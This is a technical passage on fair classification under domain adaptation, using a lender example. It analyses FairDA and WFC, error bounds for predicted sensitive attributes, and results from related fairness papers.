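FairDA and WFC lower ε_S by training on the old market's records and lower d by alignment. Neither controls λ, which depends on the sex of people in the new market. Because alignment changes the representation, λ can rise as d falls, whereas it would stay constant if the features were fixed.

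*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails as badly as possible. In the lender's terms, suppose each person has a single score. Old customers' scores are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are women. New applicants' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are women. The rule "a woman has a score between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly in both markets, so λ is zero.

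Suppose the encoder now adds 1 to every old score and subtracts 1 from every new one. Scores in both markets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can tell the markets apart. But the women are now in the upper half of the old market and the lower half of the new one. At any given score, a prediction that is right in one market is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and a predictor that makes no mistakes about old customers will get every new applicant's sex wrong. The lender would observe zero source error and zero divergence, even though λ had risen from 0 to 1.

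This example is consistent with WFC's assumption of covariate shift. A single rule was right in both markets before the encoder changed the scores, so the probability of being a woman given the original features was the same in both. Zhao and colleagues prove a second bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two markets' true rules for assigning the attribute. Under covariate shift this difference is zero, so a low source error and good alignment are enough for a low target error. But when the predictor uses a representation, covariate shift has to hold for the representation too. The encoder can break it by giving women from one market the same representation as men from the other, which is easiest when the original features of the two markets barely overlap.

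A related problem arises when the encoder discards information. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a trade-off between the divergence, defined as a maximum over classifiers, and the best joint error, defined as a minimum. A representation with less information leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the divergence tends to fall and the error tends to rise. In the extreme case, an encoder that gives everyone the same representation aligns the markets perfectly but makes the attribute predictor no better than guessing.

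### When the share of women differs

Attribute shift, which Liang and colleagues assume for FairDA, creates a more predictable conflict. Suppose women make up half of old customers but 20% of new applicants. If the representations are fully aligned, the attribute predictor receives the same mix of inputs in both markets, so it labels the same share q of people as women in both.

The predictor's error rate in each market is at least the difference between q, the share of people it labels as women, and the actual share of women. That difference is |0.5 − q| in the old market and |0.2 − q| in the new one, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.3 whatever q is. A predictor that is perfect in the old market will label half of the new applicants as women. Out of 1,000 new applicants, at least 300 of the 800 men will be mislabeled, however informative the original features were.

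The harm from alignment can exceed this minimum. In the earlier example, the lender had one yes-or-no feature, which 80% of women and 20% of men had in both markets. A predictor that uses the feature is wrong about 20% of people in each market. But half of old customers have the feature and only 32% of new applicants do, so an encoder that applies one fixed rule can align the markets only by ignoring it. The predictor then does best in the new market by classifying everyone as a man. It is still wrong about 20% of new applicants, but it now identifies no women, so it cannot be used to measure a gap between groups.

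WFC has the same conflict. If the representation were 1 for each woman and 0 for each man, the Wasserstein distance between the markets would be 0.3. Training could reduce it only by moving some women's representations towards 0 or some men's towards 1.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For any method in which both domains share a predictor:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_A − D_Z)²

D_A measures how much the group proportions differ between the domains, and D_Z how much the representations differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when D_A is at least as large as D_Z. With shares of 50% and 20% and perfect alignment, it gives a minimum of 0.037, compared with 0.3 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Both the bound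 and a small extension of the direct argument cover partial alignment. In the extension, if the share of people the predictor labels as women is 10 points higher in the old market than in the new one, the minimum falls from 30 points to 20.

They also tested for the effect by training domain-adversarial networks to recognise digits, moving between three image datasets that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four transfers that they plotted, accuracy on the target peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The lender would therefore have to stop training near the peak, but it cannot tell where the peak is without the new applicants' sex. The regional test described earlier could help it choose α and the stopping point, but the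 settings it picks at home may not be the best ones abroad.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine full alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. That criticism is justified if the share of women changes from 50% to 20%. If it changed only from 50% to 48%, the combined source and target error would be at least 2 percentage points, which a lender might accept. In theory, WFC is less vulnerable to this problem than FairDA because Leteno and colleagues assume similar group proportions in the two domains.

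The remedy in that paper's title is to match representations within each group, so that women in the old market resemble women in the new one, and men resemble men. The lender does not know which new applicants are women, but it can get closer to this by weighting its old customers. With the weights calculated earlier, each woman in the old market counts as 0.4 of a person and each man as 1.6, so the weighted old market is also 20% women. Aligning it with the new market then no longer forces any errors. This depends on the estimate of the new market's proportions. If the lender believes 30% of new applicants are women when 20% are, the error rates in the weighted old market and the new market must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

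The lender also has to apply the weights to the discriminator's loss, L_d. If it applies them only to L_A, the discriminator still compares a market that is half women with one that is one-fifth women, and the conflict remains. In Liang and colleagues' formulas, neither L_A nor L_d includes the weights, so it is unclear whether FairDA's alignment corrects for the shift that its theory assumes.

The lender can also relax the alignment by requiring new applicants' representations to fall where old customers' representations also occur, without requiring the same proportions in each place. The new market has 0.4 times the old market's share of women and 1.6 times its share of men. A rule that tolerated ratios of up to 1.6 would therefore allow a representation that separated the sexes perfectly, whereas full alignment would not. A small α or η relaxes the alignment more crudely, since it tolerates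 every kind of difference between the markets, including those that mislead the attribute predictor.

### What adaptation did for WFC's predictor

Leteno and colleagues measured their attribute predictor's accuracy directly. Because plain transfer to Bios already worked well, they made the task harder by deleting about 40 gendered words, such as "he", "her", "husband" and "queen", from the generated descriptions. They then trained predictors on the remaining text, with and without Wasserstein alignment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

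| Training | Accuracy on the descriptions (source) | Accuracy on Bios (target) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.3 ± 3.2 | 75.3 ± 13.9 |
| η = 0.5 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 96.5 ± 0.9 |
| η = 1 | 81.3 ± 0.7 | 98.0 ± 0.2 |
| η = 2 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |

With η = 1, the predictor was almost as accurate as the one trained on the descriptions with their gendered words intact. The results also varied much less between runs. Without adaptation, some runs did well and others poorly, and a lender could not have known whether its predictor came from a good run or a poor one.

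The comparison probably overstates the benefit of alignment, though, because the adapted predictors trained for 15,000 epochs and the unadapted one for only 20. Accuracy on the source also rose, from 65.3% to 81.3%, and there is no obvious reason why aligning two datasets would make the source easier to classify. Leteno and colleagues credit the adaptation for this rise, but it could also be that the unadapted predictor was undertrained. A run of 15,000 epochs with η = 0 would have distinguished the two explanations.

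They report the source accuracies that accompany the best performance on the target, which suggests that they used the target's true attributes to decide which stage of training to report. Our lender could not do this. The choice of η matters less, since all three values gave at least 95.9%.

The test was also easier than it sounds because the gendered words were removed only from the source, so the biographies the predictor had to label still contained "he" and "she". That explains how it could be more accurate on the target than on the data it learned from. A lender is more likely to face the reverse, where clues in the old market are weaker or absent in the new one, and alignment cannot restore clues that are missing from the new applicants' records.

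## Training a fair classifier on predicted attributes

FairDA and WFC both try to make the credit model's decisions unrelated to Â, the predicted sex of each new applicant. Whether the decisions are then also unrelated to applicants' true sex depends on the predictor's mistakes. Each method has a theorem about this, but the two theorems rest on very different conditions.

### FairDA's second adversary

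The part of FairDA that trains the credit model has three networks of its own:

- The encoder, h₂, turns an applicant's features into a representation, Z = h₂(X).
- The outcome predictor, f_Y, uses Z to predict whether the applicant will repay.
- The adversary, f_a, uses Z to guess Â, the sex that the attribute predictor assigned to the applicant.

All three train on the new market's data. Liang and colleagues give the outcome predictor the usual cross-entropy loss, L_Y. The adversary's loss compares "predicted women", the people whom the attribute predictor labels as women, with "predicted men":

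L_a = −[average over predicted women of log f_a(Z)] − [average over predicted men of log(1 − f_a(Z))]

Here f_a(Z) is the probability, according to the adversary, that the person is a predicted woman. The combined objective is:

minimise over h₂ and f_Y, maximise over f_a: L_Y − βL_a

The lender trains the three networks in turn, as it does in the first part of FairDA. It adjusts the adversary to lower L_a, the outcome predictor to lower L_Y, and the encoder to lower L_Y − βL_a, so that Z stays useful for predicting repayment and becomes less useful for guessing Â. The weight β sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to make Â harder to guess from Z. After training, the lender keeps only h₂ and f_Y, so it does not have to predict an applicant's sex to decide on a loan.

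(Liang and colleagues leave out the minus signs in L_a, as they do in the domain loss L_d. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, use an objective of the same form for particle physics, with consistent signs.)

### What the adversary can achieve

Let p₁(z) be the share of predicted women whose representation is z, and p₀(z) the share of predicted men. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that the best possible adversary answers p₁(z) / (p₁(z) + p₀(z)). With that adversary, the loss becomes:

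L_a = log 4 − 2 × JSD(p₁, p₀)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The encoder therefore maximizes L_a by giving predicted women and predicted men the same distribution of representations.

Suppose Z is either 0 or 1, and is 1 for 60% of predicted women and 40% of predicted men. The best adversary outputs 0.6 for people with Z = 1 and 0.4 for everyone else, and its loss is 1.346. If Z were 1 for half of each group, the best adversary would output 0.5 for everyone, and its loss would be log 4, or 1.386.

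Liang and colleagues apply this result to the whole objective and conclude that its optimum requires the two distributions to be equal. But the objective also contains L_Y, and if predicted women and predicted men repay at different rates, making the distributions equal reduces accuracy. Louppe and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the optimum is a classifier that is both as accurate as possible and independent of the attribute if one exists, and otherwise a compromise that depends on the weight. No such classifier exists for the original table of 300 applicants, because a perfectly accurate model would not satisfy demographic parity there. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues tried values of β from 0.0001 to 1 and found that larger values consistently gave fairer predictions.

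Training may also stop short of the optimum without the lender noticing. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to recover the writer's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. But a fresh network of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, or 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed the information completely. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) gives two likely causes, an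 adversary with too little capacity and an attribute that is correlated with the outcome.

The lender can run the same test because it has Â for every new applicant. If a newly trained classifier can predict Â from the finished representations, FairDA has not reached the optimum its theorem assumes.

### From predicted groups to true groups

By FairDA's Theorem 1, the credit model achieves demographic parity with respect to applicants' true sex if three conditions hold. First, Z has the same distribution for predicted women and predicted men. Second, Â is unrelated to Z among women and among men, which is the conditional independence assumption. Third, the predictor does not guess at random.

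One identity is enough to prove this. Let a be the share of women among predicted women, P(A = 1 | Â = 1), and let b be the share of women among predicted men, P(A = 1 | Â = 0). Suppose the lender approves a share r₁ of all women and r₀ of all men. Conditional independence means that women have the approval rate r₁ whether the predictor labels them correctly or not, and that men have the rate r₀ in the same way. Therefore:

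approval rate of predicted women = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

approval rate of predicted men = b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

gap between predicted groups = (a − b) × gap between true groups

For example, suppose women make up 80% of predicted women and 30% of predicted men, so the factor is 0.5. If the lender approves 50% of women and 58% of men, it approves 51.6% of predicted women and 55.6% of predicted men. The lender measures a gap of 4 percentage points, but the true gap is 8 points.

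The theorem follows because, if the measured gap is zero and a differs from b, the true gap must be zero. This holds for any event that depends only on Z, so the whole distribution of representations must be the same for true women and true men.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the identity for datasets in which some people's recorded group is wrong, for instance because they hid it in a survey. They use the identity to tighten the fairness constraint. With a factor of 0.5, a lender that wants a true gap of at most 5 points should train its model to a measured gap of at most 2.5 points, which it can do with any standard method that accepts such a limit. They also prove the identity for equal opportunity, with a and b calculated among people who would repay, while Liang and colleagues prove it only for demographic parity.

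The predictor does not have to be accurate for the theorem to hold. With shares of 55% and 45%, a measured gap of exactly zero still implies a true gap of zero. But the factor is now 0.1, so a measured gap of one point corresponds to a true gap of ten points. Since training rarely removes the measured gap completely, a weak predictor gives the lender little assurance that the true gap is small.

*FairSplit* (2026) illustrates the problem by testing its debiasing method with randomly corrupted sensitive labels on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Without debiasing, the demographic parity gap was 52.8 points. With 10% of the sensitive labels flipped at random, the method still cut the gap to 28.3 points, but with 30% flipped the benefit disappeared. This was a favourable case, because random flips satisfy conditional independence by design. Deleting 30% of the labels did much less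 harm, leaving a gap of 28.0 points.

The lender also needs the values of a and b in the new market, and under attribute shift these change with the share of women. In the earlier example with a single feature, the factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the old market and 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 in the new one. A measured gap of 4.4 points in the new market corresponds to a true gap of 10, but a lender using the old factor would calculate 7.3.

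### Problems with the theorem's conditions

Liang and colleagues express the condition that the predictor is not random as P(A = 1 | Â = 1) ≠ P(A = 0 | Â = 1). This only requires a ≠ 0.5, but their proof divides by a − b, so it requires a ≠ b. Their later journal version has the same condition.

The printed condition admits some uninformative predictors and excludes some informative ones. Suppose that 70% of new applicants are women and the predictor labels people by tossing a coin. Women are then 70% of both predicted groups, which satisfies the printed condition. If the lender approves 50% of women and 90% of men, it approves 62% of each predicted group, so it measures no gap when the true gap is 40 points. Conversely, the single-feature predictor in the new market, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.06, violates the printed condition even though it is informative and the theorem works for it. Replacing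 the condition with a ≠ b solves both problems.

Conditional independence is harder to justify. Liang and colleagues argue that it generally holds because FairDA uses separate encoders for Â and Z. But both encoders read the same features X, so anything unusual about an applicant can affect both outputs, even if the two networks have completely different weights. Suppose the predictor labels as women exactly the applicants who have a particular feature, the credit model approves exactly those applicants, and 80% of women have the feature. Then 80% of all women are approved, but the approval rate is 100% among women the predictor labels correctly and 0% among those it mislabels.

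The assumption would hold if the predictor and the credit model relied on features unrelated to each other among women and among men. First names and repayment records might nearly meet this condition. The assumption would also hold if the predictor never made mistakes. The lender can test it in the old market by comparing the credit model's approval rates for women the predictor labels correctly and women it labels incorrectly, and doing the same for men. If the assumption fails, the measured gap can be too large or too small by an amount that the identity does not account for.

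FairGNN, a method for data on people linked in a network, also combines an attribute estimator, an adversary and a classifier. It trains the estimator on records of the sensitive attribute for some people in the dataset where it will be used. According to Wang and colleagues, its guarantee depends on having enough of these records to train an accurate estimator, and the method is unsuitable when the attribute is missing for everyone. FairDA has no such records in the target, so its estimator's accuracy depends on the source.

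### WFC's measure of dependence

WFC has no adversary that guesses Â. Leteno and colleagues instead penalise the Wasserstein dependency measure, which for any two variables U and V is:

I_W(U, V) = W₁(p(U, V), p(U)p(V))

I_W is the Wasserstein distance between p(U, V), the joint distribution of U and V, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent but their individual distributions were unchanged. It is therefore zero when U and V are independent.

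In the original table, the lender approves 174 of 300 applicants:

| | Actual | If approval were independent of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 50 | 58 |
| Women refused | 50 | 42 |
| Men approved | 124 | 116 |
| Men refused | 76 | 84 |

To turn the first column into the second, we move eight women from refused to approved and eight men from approved to refused, which is 16 people out of 300. Leteno and colleagues represent each category as a vector, such as (1, 0) for approved and (0, 1) for refused. The distance between these two vectors is 2 under the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute differences. The dependency measure is therefore 16/300 × 2 ≈ 0.107.

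Lemma 1 connects this number to demographic parity. For a yes-or-no decision and the 1-norm, it reduces to:

I_W(Ŷ, A) = 2 × [sum over groups of P(A = a) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate|]

Women are 8 points below the overall rate and men 4 points above it, so the formula gives 2 × (⅓ × 0.08 + ⅔ × 0.04) = 0.107 again. When the two groups are the same size, the measure equals the demographic parity gap. The lemma includes a similar formula for equal opportunity.

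The lender cannot train directly on I_W(Ŷ, A), because it does not know A and because Ŷ jumps from refusal to approval at a threshold. A small change in the model's weights usually changes no decisions, so it produces no training signal. WFC therefore uses the last hidden layer of each network, Z_y in the outcome model and Z_a in the attribute predictor, and minimises:

L_Y + β I_W(Z_y, Z_a)

To estimate the penalty, Leteno and colleagues give a critic real pairs, in which Z_y and Z_a come from the same text, and shuffled pairs, in which each Z_y is matched with the Z_a of a random text to imitate independence. They train the critic to score real pairs differently from shuffled ones, and the outcome model to shrink that difference. Because the attribute predictor's weights are fixed, training cannot lower the penalty by making the predictor worse.

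If Z_y and Z_a were independent, Ŷ and Â would be too, because the networks calculate them from those layers. Leteno and colleagues prove an upper bound on I_W(Ŷ, Â) for partial dependence, which depends on I_W(Z_y, Z_a) and on how confidently both networks predict. Confidence matters because a small change in the hidden layer can reverse the decision for someone close to the threshold.

### Why hidden layers work better than hard labels

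WFC uses Z_y in place of Ŷ because it needs a training signal. This reason does not apply to Z_a. The attribute predictor does not change, so WFC could use its yes-or-no label Â instead. Leteno and colleagues tried Â, as well as other layers. In the table, the fairness score is 100 when true positive rates are equal for both groups in every class, and accuracy is averaged over classes.

| Penalty calculated from | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness |
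|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.3 | 85.1 | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| Last hidden layers | 82.4 | 89.0 | 75.2 | 91.4 |
| First hidden layers | 81.9 | 86.7 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| Output scores | 82.1 | 87.5 | 73.5 | 70.2 |
| Last hidden layer of the outcome model, with hard label Â | 82.6 | 87.5 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

The choice of layer made only a small difference on Bios, but on Moji, using hard labels removed almost all of the benefit. The attribute predictors were 99% accurate on Bios and 88.5% accurate on Moji. They were trained on the same dataset as the classifier, so the comparison of layers includes no errors from transfer.

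Leteno and colleagues do not explain the result, but a possible reason is that a hard label discards the predictor's uncertainty. An applicant with a 51% chance of being a woman gets the same label as one with a 99% chance. If the lender knew the exact probability P(A = 1 | X) for each applicant and made decisions independent of it, those decisions would satisfy demographic parity even when many hard labels were wrong, because the features contain no further information about sex. Unlike Â, Z_a can preserve this probability. However, Z_a may also hold information unrelated to sex, and the penalty discourages the outcome model from using that too.

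WFC's penalty can also make a model treat groups more equally while leaving its hidden representation, Z_y, far from independent of gender. After WFC was trained on Bios, a separate classifier could still predict gender from Z_y with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.0% without the penalty. Raising β from 1 to 100 reduced this to 77.7%, but the fairness score fell from 89.0 to 87.9 and WFC's own accuracy from 82.4 to 81.2.

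### The same idea applied to photographs

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Transferable Knowledge for Fairness-aware Image Classification*, also use the hidden features of a fixed attribute predictor. Their source is UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled with sex, age and race, and their target is CelebA, where the task is to predict whether human labellers called a face attractive. They train with CelebA's attractiveness labels and use its sex labels only to measure the gap afterwards. The method has the same inputs as FairDA and WFC, but it does not align the two domains.

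Hwang and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. For the first, they compare a photograph with two others and use the attribute predictor's features to find which of the two is further from it. They then train the target model to place that one closer than the other. This weakens the link between the two sets of features but does not make them independent, because a model that fully satisfied the penalty would reverse the order of the distances. For the second, they split the target photographs into two clusters based on the attribute predictor's features and train the target model to bring the clusters' representations closer together. Since the predictor learned sex, age and race at once, the clusters may not correspond to women and men.

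The equal opportunity gap between women and men fell from 25.7 points to 10.2. When the method learned from CelebA's own sex labels instead, the gap was 9.3, only about one point smaller than with another dataset. Two adversarial methods that learned sex from UTKFace left gaps of about 21 points. With CelebA's own labels, one left a gap of 12.9 points and the other 17.8, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which method produced which gap.

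Hwang and colleagues report only true positive rates for CelebA, which rose from 64% to 87% for men and from 90% to 97% for women. A better model could produce that pattern, but so could one that simply labels more people attractive. A model that labeled everyone attractive would have no gap between men's and women's true positive rates. Without false positive rates or overall accuracy, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came with more wrong predictions.

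### How much unfairness attribute errors can hide

Hwang and colleagues offer no guarantee about true groups, whereas Leteno and colleagues prove one in Lemma 2. With the 1-norm, it is:

I_W(Ŷ, A) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Â) + 4 × P(Â ≠ A)

For a general p-norm, the 4 becomes 2 × 2^(1/p). The left side is the dependence that the lender cares about, and the first term on the right is the dependence it can measure. The proof goes from one to the other in three steps:

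1. Start with the joint distribution of decisions and true sex, and replace true sex with predicted sex. Only mislabelled people move, each by a distance of 2, so the cost is at most twice the error rate.
2. Move from the joint distribution of Ŷ and Â to the one in which they are independent. By definition, this costs I_W(Ŷ, Â).
3. In that independent distribution, replace predicted sex with true sex, which again costs at most twice the error rate.

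The direct distance cannot exceed the total cost of this route, which gives the bound.

When the groups are the same size, I_W(Ŷ, A) is the demographic parity gap and cannot exceed 1. An error rate of 2% adds 0.08 to the bound, so a lender that measures no dependence knows that the true gap is at most 8 percentage points. An error rate of 25% adds 1.0, the maximum possible gap, so the bound is uninformative.

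A contrived example comes close to the bound. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants are women and the predictor's only mistakes are 20 women whom it labels as men, an error rate of 2%. The lender approves those 20, along with 18 of the 480 women whom the predictor labels correctly, and refuses every man. The approval rates are 3.75% for predicted women and 3.85% for predicted men, so the measured gap is 0.1 percentage points, although the true gap is 7.6 points.

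The lender does not know the error rate in the new market, so Theorem 4 replaces it with the domain adaptation bound from the previous sections. Under covariate shift:

I_W(Ŷ, A) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Â) + 4 × (ε_S + ½d + λ)

This is much weaker in practice. WFC's best adapted predictor had an error rate of 18.7% in the source and 2.0% on Bios. With groups of equal size, the actual error rate on Bios would add 0.08, but the source error alone adds 0.75, before the lender includes d and λ.

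### What each guarantee requires

| | FairDA's Theorem 1, corrected | WFC's Lemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of attribute errors | Unrelated to Z among women and among men | Any pattern |
| Accuracy of the attribute predictor | Any, provided a ≠ b | High |
| Measured dependence | Exactly zero | Any amount |
| Conclusion | True gap is zero | True dependence is below a limit |

Suppose a new market has equal numbers of women and men, the predictor mislabels 10% of each, and the measured gap is 4 points. With conditional independence, the measured gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true gap, so the true gap is 5 points. Without it, Lemma 2 guarantees only that the true gap is at most 44 points. Almost all of FairDA's apparent precision therefore comes from an assumption about which people the predictor mislabels.

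For biographies, where predictors transfer with about 2% error, Lemma 2 gives a useful limit without assuming conditional independence. On the Taiwanese credit data, the best predictor has an AUC of 0.65 and would typically mislabel nearly 40% of people if the groups were the same size, well above the 25% at which Lemma 2 stops being informative. Theorem 1 would still apply if conditional independence held, but its factor would be only about 0.2, so the true gap would be about five times the measured gap.

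## How errors in predicted attributes distort fairness

FairDA's theorem applies only if the attribute predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the credit model's decisions among women and among men. When they are related, a lender can measure no gap and still treat women and men very differently, even if its predictor is as accurate as the features allow.

### A gap that the predicted attribute hides

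Suppose the lender knows two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, x₁ and x₂. They behave like independent fair coins, so each combination describes a quarter of the applicants. The probability that an applicant is a woman (A = 1) depends on both. Per 1,000 applicants:

| x₁, x₂ | Probability of being a woman | Women | Men | Best guess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 225 | 25 | Woman | Approve |
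| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 150 | 100 | Woman | Refuse |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 150 | Man | Approve |
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 25 | 225 | Man | Refuse |

The best guess at each applicant's sex is Â = x₁, which is right for 75% of applicants. The lender's classifier outputs x₂. It approves 250 of the 500 predicted women and 250 of the 500 predicted men, so the demographic parity gap on Â is zero. But it approves 325 of the 500 actual women (65%) and 175 of the 500 actual men (35%), so the actual gap is 30 percentage points.

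The classifier approves 80% of the women whom the predictor mislabels as men and 60% of the women whom the predictor labels correctly, so the mislabelled women raise the approval rate of predicted men. The classifier approves 20% of the men mislabelled as women and 40% of the correctly labelled men, so the mislabelled men lower the approval rate of predicted women. The multiplication identity in the previous section can't be used to detect these effects, because it would turn a measured gap of zero into a true gap of zero.

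The lender could have found the gap with the same predictor. If it counts each applicant by their predicted probability of being a woman (0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1), instead of rounding to 1 or 0, it gets the correct figure of 325 approved women out of 500. This works for demographic parity whenever decisions depend only on X and the predicted probabilities are right for the new applicants. In a new market, the second condition is the covariate shift assumption.

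Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that a prediction can be independent of the best guess at an attribute without being independent of the attribute itself. They call the result folklore because they could find no earlier reference for it. In their counterexample, the best guess is right for 90% of people, and the model's scores have the same distribution in both predicted groups. Half of each predicted group therefore scores in the lower half of the range, but the shares in the true groups are 40% and 60%.

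The proposition also covers lenders that set a separate approval threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose. Such a lender might build a model that is fair when given each person's true group, then give it the best guess instead. In another of the paper's counterexamples, half of each group gets a high score when the model receives the true attribute, but when it receives the guess, the share in one group falls to a quarter while the other stays at half.

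### A false gap from the best possible predictor

Errors can also create a gap where none exists. In their Theorem 1, Awasthi and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible predictor can give an estimated equal opportunity gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero. Their example, translated into 600 loan applicants, looks like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 100 | 100 |
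| Would repay, refused | 100 | 100 |
| Would not repay, approved | 100 | 0 |
| Would not repay, refused | 0 | 100 |

Creditworthy women and creditworthy men both have a 50% chance of approval, so the true gap is zero. The classifier approves everyone who has a certain feature, and no other feature varies. Of the people with this feature, 200 are women and 100 are men, so the best guess for all of them is "woman". The best guess for everyone else is "man". The lender therefore approves every predicted woman and refuses every predicted man, which gives an estimated gap of 100 percentage points. Guessing each person's sex by tossing a coin would give a better estimate.

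Averaging probabilities helps less here than it did before. It puts the approval rates of creditworthy women and men at 67% and 33%, which is still a false gap of 33 points. The predictor learned how sex relates to the feature among all applicants, but there is no relation among those who would repay. To estimate an equal opportunity gap, the lender needs P(A | X, Y = 1) rather than P(A | X). It has repayment records for its old customers, so it could train a predictor on only those who repaid, but it would then have to assume that P(A | X, Y = 1) is the same in the new market.

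### Accuracy is a poor guide to the estimate

Awasthi and colleagues also tested seven attribute predictors on Adult, a dataset of US census records. They trained one model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and used each attribute predictor to estimate that model's equal opportunity gap between women and men. The true gap was −11.5 points, where the sign gives the direction. Five of the seven results were:

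| Attribute predictor | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | −12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | −14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | −20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | −10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | −12.0 |

The support vector machine's accuracy was less than one point below the random forest's, but its estimate was nine points too large. The least accurate predictor, which used only marital status, occupation and relationship to the rest of the household, gave the closest estimate. Its lead over the random forest is too small to mean much, because the results come from a single income model and have no margins of error. The support vector machine's nine-point error is harder to dismiss, and a lender that compared these predictors on accuracy alone would have had little reason to avoid that model.

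Six of the seven predictors overestimated the gap. If their errors were unrelated to the income model's predictions among women and men who earn more than $50,000, the errors could only shrink the gap. The errors and the predictions must therefore be related, as one would expect when both models use the same census features.

### Why unequal errors can help

Even when the errors are unrelated to the decisions, a predictor that makes the same number of mistakes can give a better or worse estimate depending on whom it mislabels. Let g₁ be the share of creditworthy men whom the predictor mislabels, and g₂ the share of creditworthy women. If there are equal numbers of each, Awasthi and colleagues show that:

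estimated gap = true gap × |1 − g₁ − g₂| / (1 − (g₁ − g₂)²)

If the predictor mislabels 20% of each group, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. If it makes the same total number of mistakes but mislabels 40% of women and no men, the factor is 0.6 / 0.84, or 0.71, and the same gap appears as 7.1 points.

For example, suppose a predictor mislabels 40 people in a group of 100 women and 100 men. If the errors are split equally, women make up 80% of the predicted women and 20% of the predicted men, a difference of 60 points. If all the errors fall on women, the predictor labels 60 people as women, all correctly, and the 140 predicted men include 40 women, or 29%. The difference is then 71 points, because the share of women rises by 20 points among predicted women but by only 9 points among predicted men.

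Theorem 2 in the same paper proves that, for a fixed number of errors and groups of equal size, the most unequal split of errors between the groups is always the best. A lender cannot apply this just by moving the predictor's threshold, since that usually changes the total number of errors. The uneven predictor would also estimate that women are 30% of creditworthy applicants when they are 50%, so its estimates of group proportions would need to be corrected before use.

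If the lender knows the factor, it can divide the estimated gap by that factor. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers from the FIFA 20 video game. One model used age and a skill rating to predict whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another predicted nationality from the player's name. The true gap between the nationalities averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average. Correcting it using 100 players of known nationality reduced the error to 5.4 points, while estimating the gap from those 100 players alone gave an error of 8.4.

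The correction suits the footballer data because a player's name probably adds no information about his age or skill once his wage and nationality are known. On the Adult dataset, where the errors were clearly related to the income predictions, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

### Using only confident predictions

One response to these errors is to ignore the people whose attribute is hard to predict. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, do this with a method called FairDSR:

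1. Train a network to predict the attribute from records that include it. A second network, the "teacher", keeps a running average of the first one's weights. Training also pulls the first network's outputs towards the teacher's for people the teacher is fairly sure about, including people whose attribute is unknown.
2. Run the teacher several times on each person, switching off random parts of it each time, and average the resulting probabilities. Then calculate their entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 for an even split between two groups.
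3. Discard everyone whose entropy is above a threshold, and train the classifier on the rest with a fairness constraint on their predicted attributes.

The best thresholds were 0.30 for Adult and 0.60 for COMPAS, the dataset of US criminal defendants. These correspond to confidence of about 91% and 71% in a person's predicted group. A variant keeps everyone but gives more weight to confident predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

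| Fairness constraint uses | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS parity gap | COMPAS equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attributes | 85.1 | 17.1 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| True attributes | 82.9 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| All predictions | 82.9 | 0.9 | 63.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Confident predictions | 83.0 | 0.7 | 67.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| All, weighted by confidence | 84.6 | 3.2 | 67.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

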